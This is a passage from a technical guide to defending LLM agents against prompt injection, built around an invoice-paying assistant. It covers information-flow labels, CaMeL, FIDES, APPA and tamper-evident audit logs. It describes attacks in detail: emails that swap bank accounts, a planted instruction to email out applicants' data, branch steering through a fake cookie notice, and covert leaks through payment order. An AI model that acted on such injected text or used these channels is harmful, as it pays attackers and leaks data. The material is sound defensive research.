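|---|---|---|---|
| The paper merchant's account, which the invoice doesn't mention | Yes | No | Allow |
| The paper merchant's account, which the invoice repeats | Yes | Yes | Allow |
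| The attacker's account | No | Yes | Refuse |
| A number that the model made up | No | No | Refuse |

In the second row, the model may well have copied the number from the email. The payment can still go ahead, because the money goes to the same account whichever source the model used. A stricter rule that refused any value found in an untrusted source would block payment of most genuine invoices, since suppliers usually print their account numbers on them. It would also let anyone stop payments to a supplier by quoting its account number in an email.

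On AgentDojo, AGENTCAP as a whole cut the attack success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

An origin check accepts a trusted value even if the agent uses it for the wrong purpose. Suppose an email about the paper merchant's invoice gives the timber merchant's account number. That number is on the supplier list, so a firm relying only on the origin check would pay the wrong supplier. The firm's payment rule would catch this mismatch, but *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) describes a more general remedy called AuthorityFlow. It identifies the facts needed to derive a value and traces each one to a passage in a source. In this case, the evidence would have to show that the account belongs to the paper merchant.

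*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) accepts values for sensitive arguments from up to three sources: the user's request, senders that the request names and the platform has authenticated, and the user's own records. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model decides which of these sources may supply each argument. Ordinary code then looks for the complete value in the permitted sources, so a trusted text that contains `notevil.com` doesn't authorise `evil.com`. On the AgentDyn benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced attack success from 49.6% to 0.3%. When there was no attack, it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed, from 46.7% to 36.7%.

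Some legitimate values don't appear in any source. If the assistant pays two invoices of €300 and €180 together, an origin check on the amount would refuse the correct total of €480 unless a trusted record contained it.

The invoice attack comes from the paper merchant's real mailbox, so authenticating the sender wouldn't stop it. The firm still has to rely on its own records and protect them. ROPE requires any value that the agent writes into a trusted record to pass a check at least as strict as the checks on that value's later uses. This prevents the agent from adding the attacker's account to the supplier list and then paying it.

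### Estimating which inputs mattered

Other methods try to remove labels that came from irrelevant inputs. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that passes on only the labels of inputs that influenced the answer. In more than 85% of cases in tests with an agent, this method produced a less restrictive label than a baseline that relied on the model's introspection.

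According to Costa and colleagues, this method also regenerates the answer from only the selected inputs. This makes the label safer because if the model doesn't receive an email the second time, it can't copy anything from that email into the answer, even if the first estimate of the email's influence was wrong. The email might still have affected which other inputs the method selected.

*RTBAS* (2025) estimates influence using either a second language model as a judge or a neural network trained to score how much each part of the context affected a tool call. Both methods can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to influence the judge as well as the agent.

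GIF measures influence from inside the model. It slightly changes the numbers that represent a passage and calculates how much the probabilities of the model's next words change. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributes an estimated 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 bits for the employer's hiring criteria and 16 for neutral text. Because even neutral text has some influence, someone has to set a threshold for how much is acceptable. GIF's mathematical guarantee covers only small changes around the actual prompt, so it doesn't limit how differently the model might have behaved if the applicant had sent an entirely different CV.

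NeuroTaint, a tool by Cai and colleagues, examines logs after the agent has finished. On 400 test scenarios, it found 93.5% of the real flows from an untrusted source to a sensitive action, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. That is accurate enough to help the bookkeeper trace where a bad payment came from. It would be less reassuring as the only safeguard against bad payments, because it misses 6.5% of real flows and an attacker could keep trying until it missed one of theirs.

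### Tools that read and send in one call

A monitor that checks labels before each call usually starts with the data the agent already has. This fails if a tool reads confidential data and sends it out in the same call. Kravchenko and colleagues give the example of `share_legal_packet`, which reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company.

Suppose the recipient is an outside lawyer, who may read everything the agent has seen so far but not the ledger.

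```
label before the call          readers {bookkeeper, owner, lawyer}   trusted
what the tool will read        readers {bookkeeper, owner}           trusted
label the call would produce   readers {bookkeeper, owner}           trusted
```

If the monitor checks only the first label, it allows the email, because the lawyer is among the readers. It detects that the tool has read the ledger only when the call returns, after the email has been sent. APPA instead combines the first two labels before the call runs. The lawyer isn't in the resulting set of readers, so APPA refuses the call.

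This works only if somebody has correctly declared what the tool reads, which makes the declaration part of the trusted base. APPA runs a second check on the tool's actual result before adding it to the agent's context. This check can protect later calls if the declaration was wrong, but it can't undo what the tool has already done, such as sending an email. If a tool has no declaration, APPA treats its label as unknown and refuses any later call that depends on that label unless a trusted procedure can determine it.

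A developer can often avoid the problem by splitting the tool in two. The agent would read the ledger with one call and send the email with another, and an ordinary check before the second call would find the ledger's label.

### Influence through choices

Data can influence an action without supplying any part of it. Denning illustrates this with a short program:

```
if a = 0 then b := c
```

The program copies `c` into `b` only if `a` is zero. If `b` and `c` started with different values, someone who knows both can tell from the final value of `b` whether `a` was zero. Information about `a` has reached `b` even though the program never copied `a`. Denning calls this an implicit flow, as opposed to the explicit flow from `c` to `b`.

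An email can affect a payment in the same way. Suppose the firm pays for paper only after delivery, and order 118 hasn't arrived. The attacker writes from the paper merchant's mailbox that the goods are on their way and asks for payment today. The assistant makes the payment, taking the supplier, account, amount and order number from the firm's own records. Every argument has a trusted origin, but the payment happens only because of the email. The money goes to the real merchant, so the attacker gains little unless the merchant is involved, but the firm has paid for goods that may never arrive.

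The methods differ most on this case. In the table, the honest invoice arrives after delivery, and the assistant takes the payment details from the firm's records.

| Method | €940 to the attacker's account | Honest invoice | Early payment to the real merchant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taint everything after the email | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Label each argument or check its origin | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
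| Estimate the email's influence on the arguments | Refuse, unless the estimate is too low | Allow, unless the estimate is too high | Allow |
| Estimate its influence on the decision to pay as well | Refuse, unless the estimate is too low | Refuse, because the invoice prompted the payment | Refuse |

The last row shows why better estimates of influence aren't enough to decide whether to allow a call. NeuroTaint tests for this kind of influence by replacing the untrusted text with neutral text and checking whether the agent would still make the call. With neutral text, the agent would make neither the early payment nor the honest one, because firms normally pay when a supplier sends an invoice.

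Denning describes a remedy by Fenton for ordinary programs. The computer attaches a security class to the program counter, which tracks the instruction to run next. When the program enters a branch, the computer combines the counter's class with the condition's class, and every write inside the branch has to follow the rules for the combined class. The counter returns to its earlier class when the branch ends.

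*SPA* (2026) uses the same idea for agents that write a plan before they act, since the branches in a written plan are visible. In an ordinary agent loop, the model reads the whole conversation before choosing each action, so every later step falls inside a branch that depends on the email. Costa and colleagues conclude that blocking all such influence would be too restrictive, so FIDES controls the data that calls carry but not what someone could infer from the sequence of calls. PACE's path check does not cover this influence either.

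The gap also matters for confidentiality. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that a program's choices can leak data efficiently. For example, an agent can pay eight invoices in 40,320 different orders, enough to encode a four-digit code for anyone who can see the payment order. The firm could close this channel by having the monitor release payments in a fixed order, such as by due date.

To prevent early payments, the firm could base the decision on a fact it trusts by adding a line to the payment rule that requires the warehouse to have recorded the delivery. An email could still prompt the assistant to propose a payment, but the monitor would refuse it until the delivery was recorded. *ARGUS* (2026) similarly distinguishes the kind of action the user has authorised from the agent's reason for choosing a particular one. It lets retrieved text prompt an action only if the evidence for that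 action belongs to the user's task. For the invoice firm, checking for a delivery record is simpler.

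## Quarantining untrusted content and releasing what is needed

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the invoice assistant to read the paper merchant's latest email, pay the invoice in it and then send the timber merchant next week's delivery times. Under strict labels, the first step can block the other two, because everything the model writes afterwards carries the email's label. The monitor blocks the payment because the label marks it as untrusted, and blocks the message because the timber merchant isn't among the people allowed to read the email.

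Costa and colleagues measured how much strict labels reduce task completion, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With no attack under way, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the tasks, while the same agent under strict labels completed 37.5%.

In quarantine, a separate process reads the untrusted text, and the text can't determine or trigger tool calls. The main agent usually needs some of what that process finds. Handing it over may require a release, which is a deliberate, authorised exception to the labels' restrictions.

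### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes values between them under variable names. A request to summarise the latest email would run like this:

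1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it never reaches the model that has the tools. Willison lets the controller pass on the quarantined model's output in one case, when that model sorts text into a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that the answer is one of them.

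Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and awkward to use, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so a bookkeeper who pastes a supplier's email into the request passes any malicious instructions in it to the privileged model.

Another gap is that the pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values they use. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model then sends the document to that address, even though it never read the attack.

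### How CaMeL closes the gap

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified this flaw and built CaMeL to fix it. Willison explains how CaMeL works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

1. A planner, which is the privileged model, reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before any tool runs.
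2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model, which must answer in a given format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and carries the labels over to anything computed from that value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

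For the paper merchant's invoice, the planner might write this program:

```
email   = latest_email(from = "paper merchant")
invoice = quarantined_model("Find the order number and amount in [email]",
                            order = whole number, amount = euros)
record  = supplier_record("paper merchant")
pay_invoice(supplier = "paper merchant", account = record.account,
            amount = invoice.amount, order = invoice.order)
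```

The attacker's paragraph about a new bank arrives too late to change the program. The quarantined model reads the new account number, but no line of the program retrieves it, so the €940 goes to the merchant's account on record.

As with ToolFence, a vague request such as "pay what the email asks for" could lead the planner to take the account number from the email too, and in that case the labels matter.

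| Argument | Source | Decision under the firm's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The bookkeeper's request | Accept |
| Account, first program | The supplier list | Accept |
| Account, worse program | The email, through the quarantined model | Refuse |
| Amount and order number | The email, through the quarantined model | Accept only if they match the order book |

The last row needs an exception, because a policy that blocked every untrusted argument would block every invoice. The exception would be risky without a further check. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) uses CaMeL's policy for a money-transfer tool to show how an injection could make the agent send a larger amount. The firm's payment rule already compares the amount with the price of the order, so it can serve as the check here.

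CaMeL's early scores date from 2025 and used older models. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives its original completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, later ran its own adaptation of CaMeL's published code on the whole benchmark, so its results may understate CaMeL's performance. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

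The interpreter also has gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) discusses two that other researchers found. One is Denning's implicit flow. When a program skips a branch because of something in an email, a variable that the branch would have changed can keep its trusted label. The other is that CaMeL retries failed programs, and the pattern of failures can reveal information. Tallam and Miller add that a loop can leak a secret number by fetching a web page that many times, since anyone with the site's access log can count the visits. They suggest capping such loops or combining the requests into one.

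### FIDES and selective hiding

The planner in Costa and colleagues' FIDES chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent loop, so it doesn't need a complete program at the start. FIDES checks each tool result before the planner receives it. If a field would make the planner's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner still sees everything else, so it might see when an email arrived but not its subject or body.

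The planner can pass a variable to a later call without reading it, which is enough to forward three emails to a colleague. Other tasks depend on what the emails say. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user asking the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one contains a meeting request.

1. The planner fetches the emails, and FIDES hides them in a variable.
2. A quarantined model answers the question "Is there a meeting request?" and can return only yes or no.
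3. The planner opens the answer.
4. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner creates the event from that variable without reading it.

With label checks on, FIDES raised task completion from 37.5% to 52.5% in banking and from 20.0% to 47.6% in the messaging service Slack. It lowered completion on travel tasks from 73% to 41%. Most travel tools were allowed to run even after the agent had read untrusted content, so hiding that content in variables brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model at the time, completed 68% of the travel tasks. No attack that broke the policies succeeded with label checks on.

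The researchers left the restricted answers out of these tests because they found that most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, so the scores don't measure how well that feature works.

### How much a yes-or-no answer can carry

FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email while rejecting free text from the same email. A yes-or-no answer is safer because it carries only one bit of information, which is too little for an instruction or an account number. A choice among eight categories carries three bits.

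The attacker may still control that bit. If the assistant asks whether an email contains an invoice, an injection can make the quarantined model answer yes when the correct answer is no. Whether this does harm depends on what the agent does next.

| Question about the email | Effect of a false yes | Effect of a false no |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain an invoice? | The assistant proposes a payment, and the order book check refuses it | An invoice waits until the supplier complains |
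| Has the firm received the goods? | The firm pays early | The firm pays late |
| Is the new bank account genuine? | The firm pays the attacker | The firm pays the account on record |

The first question is safe to ask because the firm can tolerate either wrong answer. The answers to the other two need to come from the firm's own records or from the bookkeeper.

A planner can also piece together harmful content from many small answers. Thirty-four yes-or-no answers are enough to specify any ten-digit account number. A planner that asked about an email one digit at a time would end up with the attacker's number, though each answer looked harmless. The firm should therefore limit the total information an agent can learn from one source, as well as the size of each answer.

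### APPA's disposable branches

CaMeL and FIDES both change how the main agent works. Kravchenko and colleagues wanted to keep an ordinary agent loop, so APPA quarantines only the parts of a task that need it. When the agent has to read untrusted text, it starts a branch, a temporary copy of itself. The branch reads the text, returns a small result and disappears, along with its transcript.

Before the branch reads anything, the main agent fixes the form of the result. For a supplier's email, it could be:

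```
kind    one of {invoice, question, other}
order   whole number from 1 to 9999
amount  euros and cents, from 0.01 to 1000.00
```

APPA accepts yes-or-no values, numbers within a range, choices from a closed list and short lists of these. It rejects free text and numbers without a set range, so the form has no field for the attacker's account number.

A branch starts with the main agent's label and conversation. If it started with a clean label, an agent that had read the confidential ledger could open a branch and send the figures from there. Approvals don't carry over between the main agent and a branch, so a branch can't use permission that the bookkeeper gave the main agent.

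Discarding a branch removes its text from the main agent's context but doesn't undo its actions. If the branch sent an email, that email has already gone out. APPA keeps the action in a shared record so that later checks can take it into account.

### How APPA searches for a permitted route

When APPA rejects a call, it also lists the approved steps that could make the call acceptable. The firm has to register these steps in advance.

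| Why APPA refused | What could clear the refusal |
|---|---|
| A required earlier step is missing | Carry out that step, such as logging a legal check before sending contract terms |
| The data are too confidential or too little trusted | Have a sanitiser, a program that removes or replaces the sensitive parts, make a clean copy, or get approval for this one call |
| Nobody has labelled the data | Have a registered procedure determine the label, up to a fixed limit |
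| Reading the result would restrict later calls | Read it in a branch, or accept the restriction |

In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' examples, an agent has to handle a customer's support ticket, which only staff may read, and file a public bug report. If the agent reads the ticket directly, it can't post anything publicly afterwards without special approval. It can still file the report if it reads the ticket in a branch, or reads a copy from which a sanitiser has removed the customer's details.

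The number of registered steps is finite, so the search always ends, and Kravchenko and colleagues prove that it finds a route whenever those steps allow one. The search can't account for changes it doesn't model, such as a colleague granting access to a file. The agent's model picks a route from the list but can't add one, so an injection can't make APPA grant a new exception.

### What APPA achieved

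Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 episodes with three models on two benchmarks. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 episodes where APPA was fully switched on. APPA completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of tasks on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and between 87% and 91% on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks. The attacks were capable of succeeding, and did so in 30.0% to 39.5% of Bench-Corp episodes when the researchers loosened the policies.

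Recovery accounted for most of the difference in task completion. With one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks. It completed 56.5% without branches and 35.0% without the suggested routes, and still no attack succeeded.

The corresponding author works at Archestra, which builds security software for agents, and the team designed Bench-Corp around APPA's features. APPA beat two versions of FIDES on Bench-Corp by a wide margin, but the team also wrote the FIDES policies, which left out several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests. The 1,320 episodes repeat only 44 different tasks. Even if those tasks were a random sample of office work, finding no successful attacks on them would be compatible with attacks succeeding on about 7% of tasks in general.

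### When the next step depends on the email

A program written in advance suits the invoice assistant, because most invoices need the same steps, but it suits other work badly. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* gives the example of a coding agent that must run a project's tests and fix any failures. The agent can't plan its second fix until it sees how the first one changed the test results.

AgentDojo contains few tasks like this. *Trident* counts 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as dependent on data the agent reads along the way, and *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses a narrower test, finds only six that need new planning during the run. A system that sets its plan at the start can therefore score well on AgentDojo and still fail at everyday work. *Trident* introduces a benchmark, ReplanInject, to expose this weakness. In 43 of ReplanInject's 45 tasks, part of the plan depends on untrusted content that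 also contains the attack.

One response is to plan for every case in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes a program with branches such as "if a cookie notice is visible, close it". A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports which condition holds. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of each program was fallback steps that never ran. On a benchmark of desktop tasks, the method kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without it.

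An attacker can't add a step to such a program but can still influence which branch runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. Because the program has the agent close cookie notices, the agent clicks the advertisement, which opens the attacker's website. The researchers tried two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, and built attacks that exploit the limits of both.

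The invoice firm can use branches if it accepts that an attacker may choose among them. A program could pay an invoice that matches an order, forward a question to the bookkeeper and file everything else. An attacker gains little by picking any of these, but could gain much more from a fourth branch that updated the merchant's bank details.

### Checking a plan before it runs

A checker can also examine the whole of a written program before the first tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds this step to CaMeL. It turns the planner's program into a map of possible steps, marks which values come from untrusted sources, and uses a standard verification tool to test every path against the rules. If a path breaks a rule, the tool returns it as a counterexample, which the planner uses to repair the program.

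A checker with access to the whole program can check liveness rules, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be resolved or escalated", which a monitor that only watches a run can't enforce. For example, it can find a path that opens a ticket and then ends without resolving or escalating it. It can't guarantee that the tools will work when the program calls them.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested seven unsafe versions of a security team's plan, each breaking a different rule. *CaMeLoT* caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, as the researchers expected, because the other six rules concerned the order of steps or steps still to come.

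The checker can't replace CaMeL's checks during the run, because some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are unknown beforehand. It could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. In a test on 97 tasks, 22 programs failed to do what the user wanted under either system, and the two systems made the same decision on 59 of the other 75. *CaMeLoT* treats a value as untrusted if it can't determine in advance whether the value is safe, so it also blocks some safe programs. Blocking a safe program does less harm before a run than during one, because the program hasn't done anything yet and the planner can try again.

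### Passing work between agents

If the firm divides the invoice work among several agents, each protected by CaMeL, the whole system may still be open to attack, as Peters-Gill and colleagues show. In their test, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicants' database, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The instruction didn't change that agent's program or the coordinator's. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

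The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and data. The instruction goes to the receiving agent's planner, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data travel separately as variables with their labels attached, and the planner receives only the variables' names.

| Protection | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
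| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The averages cover five models, each tested with 949 attacks. Nearly all the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection. The benchmark's attacks are therefore too weak to show how much protection helps the newest models.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the corresponding drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the program was set before the data was seen. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the coordinator's program continued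 without detecting the mismatch. An invoice coordinator could similarly request March's invoices, receive April's, and continue with those.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without policies on call arguments. Their guarantee covers which steps the agents may take, but a false amount or address could still pass between agents as a variable.

### Who may authorise a release

In APPA, a fixed rule, a person or a second model can approve a call, but the agent requesting it cannot. Each approver has a written limit on what it may approve. An approval covers one exact call and leaves the labels unchanged, so the next call needs its own approval. A second model can make mistakes or be manipulated by an injection, so it should be allowed to approve only calls where the firm could tolerate a wrong approval.

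The right approver depends on what the label protects. The bookkeeper is responsible for the supplier list and can confirm an account number. The owner, and perhaps the merchant who gave the quote, should decide whether to show one paper merchant's prices to the other. APPA can require several approvals for the same call.

The reason for a release also matters. Costa and colleagues point out that if the agent decides to send data before reading anything untrusted, the firm can assume somebody intended it. If an email prompted the request, an attacker may be choosing what the firm discloses. A rule that researchers call robust declassification prevents this by allowing releases only from a trusted context.

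A format check is a poor basis for releasing a value, since any value in a supplier's email could pass one and still be false. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that a malicious branch can return a false value in the correct form, and APPA keeps such a value untrusted unless the firm has explicitly decided otherwise.

| Value from the email | Format check | False value that passes | Check that would catch it |
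|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | Correct length and check digits | The attacker's own account | The supplier's record |
| Amount | From €0.01 to €1,000.00 | €940 for a €94 order | The price in the order book |
| Order number | A whole number | Another supplier's order | The supplier named on that order |
| Goods delivered | Yes or no | Yes, before delivery | The warehouse record |

If the value matches the firm's record, the monitor can use the record's copy instead of releasing the email's copy. Free text usually has no record to match. An injection could make the quarantined model return an empty summary of a supplier's complaint, and no format check would reveal what was missing. The assistant can still show the bookkeeper the summary, marked as untrusted, with a link to the original email.

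## Keeping an append-only audit log

Months after the bookkeeper approves a release or the monitor refuses a payment, somebody may need to find out what happened and why, so the firm needs an append-only log. Software can add entries to this log, but nobody changes or removes old ones. Each entry must hold enough detail to reconstruct a decision, and an auditor must be able to tell whether anyone has edited or omitted entries.

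### What each entry needs

For the timber merchant's €480 payment, the log might hold the following.

| Field | Example | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and time | 5102, at 10:00:05 | Links the request to its result and to other systems' records |
| Request | The invoice assistant calls `pay_invoice` | Identifies the agent and the tool |
| Effect-setting arguments | €480 to the timber merchant's account on record, order 131 | Determine what the call does |
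| Policy version | 14 | Identifies the rules in force at the time |
| Decision and reason | Allow, all six conditions passed | Lets the auditor check the decision |
| Token | 7731 | Identifies the permission that the agent used |
| Labels | Account trusted, from the supplier list; amount and order number untrusted, from an email | Trace each value to its source |
| Budget change | €480 reserved against both caps | Explains later refusals |
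| Outcome | The payment service accepted the payment | Separates attempts from completed actions |

The tool call's arguments are the most important part of a log entry, because an entry with only "`pay_invoice`, allowed" would look the same for a legitimate payment and a payment to the attacker. The policy version isn't enough to reproduce a decision, so the entry should also include the recorded values that the rule used, such as the account on record and the day's running total.

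The log should record a token's identifier, not the token itself, because anyone who could read a bearer token in the log could use it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, also leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models and raises privacy concerns, and because some providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

Their design adds fields for the versions of the agent's code and tools, any human approval, and the agent that delegated the task. Separate fields also make the log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search by field returned only the correct match. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so a real investigation would probably show a smaller difference.

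### Recording the intention before the action

Nobody may change an old entry, so the monitor can't add a payment's outcome to it later. Instead, it writes two entries with the same identifier, one for the intended payment before sending it and one for the result afterwards. If the gateway crashes in between, the log still shows that the payment may have been sent.

| When the gateway crashes | Log with both entries | Log written only afterwards |
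|---|---|---|
| Before it saves the intention | No entry, no payment | No entry, no payment |
| After it saves the intention but before it sends the payment | Intention without a result | No entry, no payment |
| After it sends the payment but before it saves the result | Intention without a result | No entry, although the money has gone |

With both entries, the bookkeeper still can't distinguish the last two cases from the log, but can see which payment to look up. If the monitor can't save the intention, it should refuse the call. If it can't save the result, the intention stays open, like an unsettled reservation, and a daily search for intentions without results will find it.

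Kodathala's aiAuthZ logs its decision before returning it to the agent's software. PunkGo, which Zhang (2026) describes in *Right to History*, keeps records of agents that run on personal computers. These agents, by contrast, run commands outside PunkGo and report the results afterwards. PunkGo checks the format of each report but not whether the output it refers to exists. If an agent crashed before reporting a command it had run, or didn't report it, PunkGo would have no record of the command.

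PunkGo also doesn't record refused actions. Zhang argues that deducting from an agent's budget for each attempt discourages probing, and notes that developers could log refusals. The invoice firm should log refusals, because the bookkeeper relies on them to notice a compromised mailbox.

### A chain of three entries

An ordinary log file doesn't reveal edits. A hash chain does, because each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before:

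```
fingerprint 1 = hash(start value,   entry 1)
fingerprint 2 = hash(fingerprint 1, entry 2)
fingerprint 3 = hash(fingerprint 2, entry 3)
```

The usual hash function, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. The fingerprints in this example are invented and much shorter.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:05, allow €480 to the timber merchant | 0000 | 4c1a |
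| 2 | 10:00:06, refuse €940 to an account ending 7706, not on record | 4c1a | 7d20 |
| 3 | 10:00:07, the payment service accepted the €480 | 7d20 | b3f8 |

Suppose an employee owns the account ending in 7706 and changes those digits in the log to hide the connection. The more thoroughly somebody checks the log, the more of it the employee has to change.

| What the employee changes | What a check of the chain finds |
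|---|---|
| The account number in entry 2 | The content of entry 2 now gives e95b, but the stored fingerprint is 7d20 |
| Entry 2's own fingerprint as well | Entry 3 still has 7d20 as its previous fingerprint |
| Both fingerprints in entry 3 as well | Nothing, because all three entries are consistent |

Deleting entry 2 would break the chain too, because entry 3 would no longer match the entry before it. aiAuthZ numbers its entries, so its checker can tell a missing entry from an altered one.

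The newest entry has the least protection, since no later entry depends on it. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A bare hash chain detected nine of the edits but not the one to the final entry. The result was the same when they deleted entries instead.

### Checkpoints held elsewhere

The employee's last step works because anyone can compute a hash. Someone who can write to the whole log can change any entry and then recompute every hash after it. The chain is then valid, so checking it again won't reveal the change.

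The remedy is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest fingerprint that somebody else keeps. If the gateway had emailed b3f8 to the firm's outside accountant, the employee's version would not match it, because that version ends in 5a07. Quarry Systems' *Audit & guarantee tiers*, the documentation for a software project, explains that a checkpoint stored beside the log would not help, because whoever rewrites the log can rewrite the checkpoint too. The project can instead save checkpoints in Amazon's storage service, locked so that even the account's owner cannot change or delete them before a set date, which is ten years away by default.

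Signing the entries is a weaker defence when the operator holds the key. aiAuthZ authenticates users' messages with keys that the gateway shares, so the gateway could produce a valid authentication code itself, as Kodathala acknowledges. The codes may satisfy the operator, but they can't prove anything to an outsider who doesn't trust the operator. Signatures made with each user's own private key would fix this.

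Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places for a checkpoint by whom an outsider has to trust.

| Where the checkpoint goes | What an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|
| A summary that the operator signs | The operator's signing key |
| A transparency log, which is a public append-only list | The organisation that runs the list |
| A timestamping authority | That authority |
| A public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running |

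For internal audits, they recommend storage that nobody can overwrite. A blockchain is worth its cost mainly when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on an intermediary. They project that a checkpoint every 100 entries would cost $6,885 per 100,000 entries on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the amount of computation on a test network and assumed the prices.

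Entries made since the last checkpoint can still be rewritten. At one entry per second, a checkpoint every 100 entries leaves up to 100 seconds of entries exposed, while a daily evening email to the accountant leaves up to a day's worth. An operator could also delay a checkpoint to edit the log first, so the accountant should ask why if the email doesn't arrive on time.

Checkpoints also let auditors catch an operator who shows them two different versions of the log. Both chains are valid, so the auditors can detect the problem only by comparing them with each other or with a shared checkpoint. But a checkpoint protects only the entries already in the log. An attacker who takes over the gateway can write false entries from then on, and later checkpoints will cover those too.

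### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

Suppose the timber merchant disputes the €480 payment and wants proof that entry 1 was in the log. With a hash chain, the firm would have to hand over every entry between that one and a checkpoint, including other suppliers' payments. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For four entries with fingerprints A, B, C and D, it looks like this:

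```
               root = hash(AB, CD)
              /                   \
     AB = hash(A, B)        CD = hash(C, D)
       /        \             /        \
      A          B           C          D
```

The root is the checkpoint. To prove that the log contains the entry whose hash is C, the firm supplies that entry together with D and AB.

1. The merchant computes C from the entry.
2. The merchant combines C with D to get CD.
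3. The merchant combines AB with CD and compares the result with the root held by the accountant.

If anyone had changed the entry, both C and the root would be different. The two fingerprints the firm supplied are called an inclusion proof.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for about a million entries (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The entries themselves would take up more than 500 megabytes at the 512 bytes per entry that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured.

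PunkGo's proofs follow the same pattern, with 14 hashes (448 bytes) for a log of 10,000 entries. Producing one took 19 milliseconds because the program first loads every stored hash, which is also why Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical. A similar proof shows that a newer log begins with an exact copy of an older one, so an auditor who keeps last month's root can confirm that nobody has changed last month's entries.

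### When a valid log is incomplete

These methods protect the log's integrity (nobody has altered its entries since they were written), but they can't establish its completeness (every action has an entry). If the assistant pays through a browser that the monitor doesn't cover, the log's chain is still valid even though the payment is missing.

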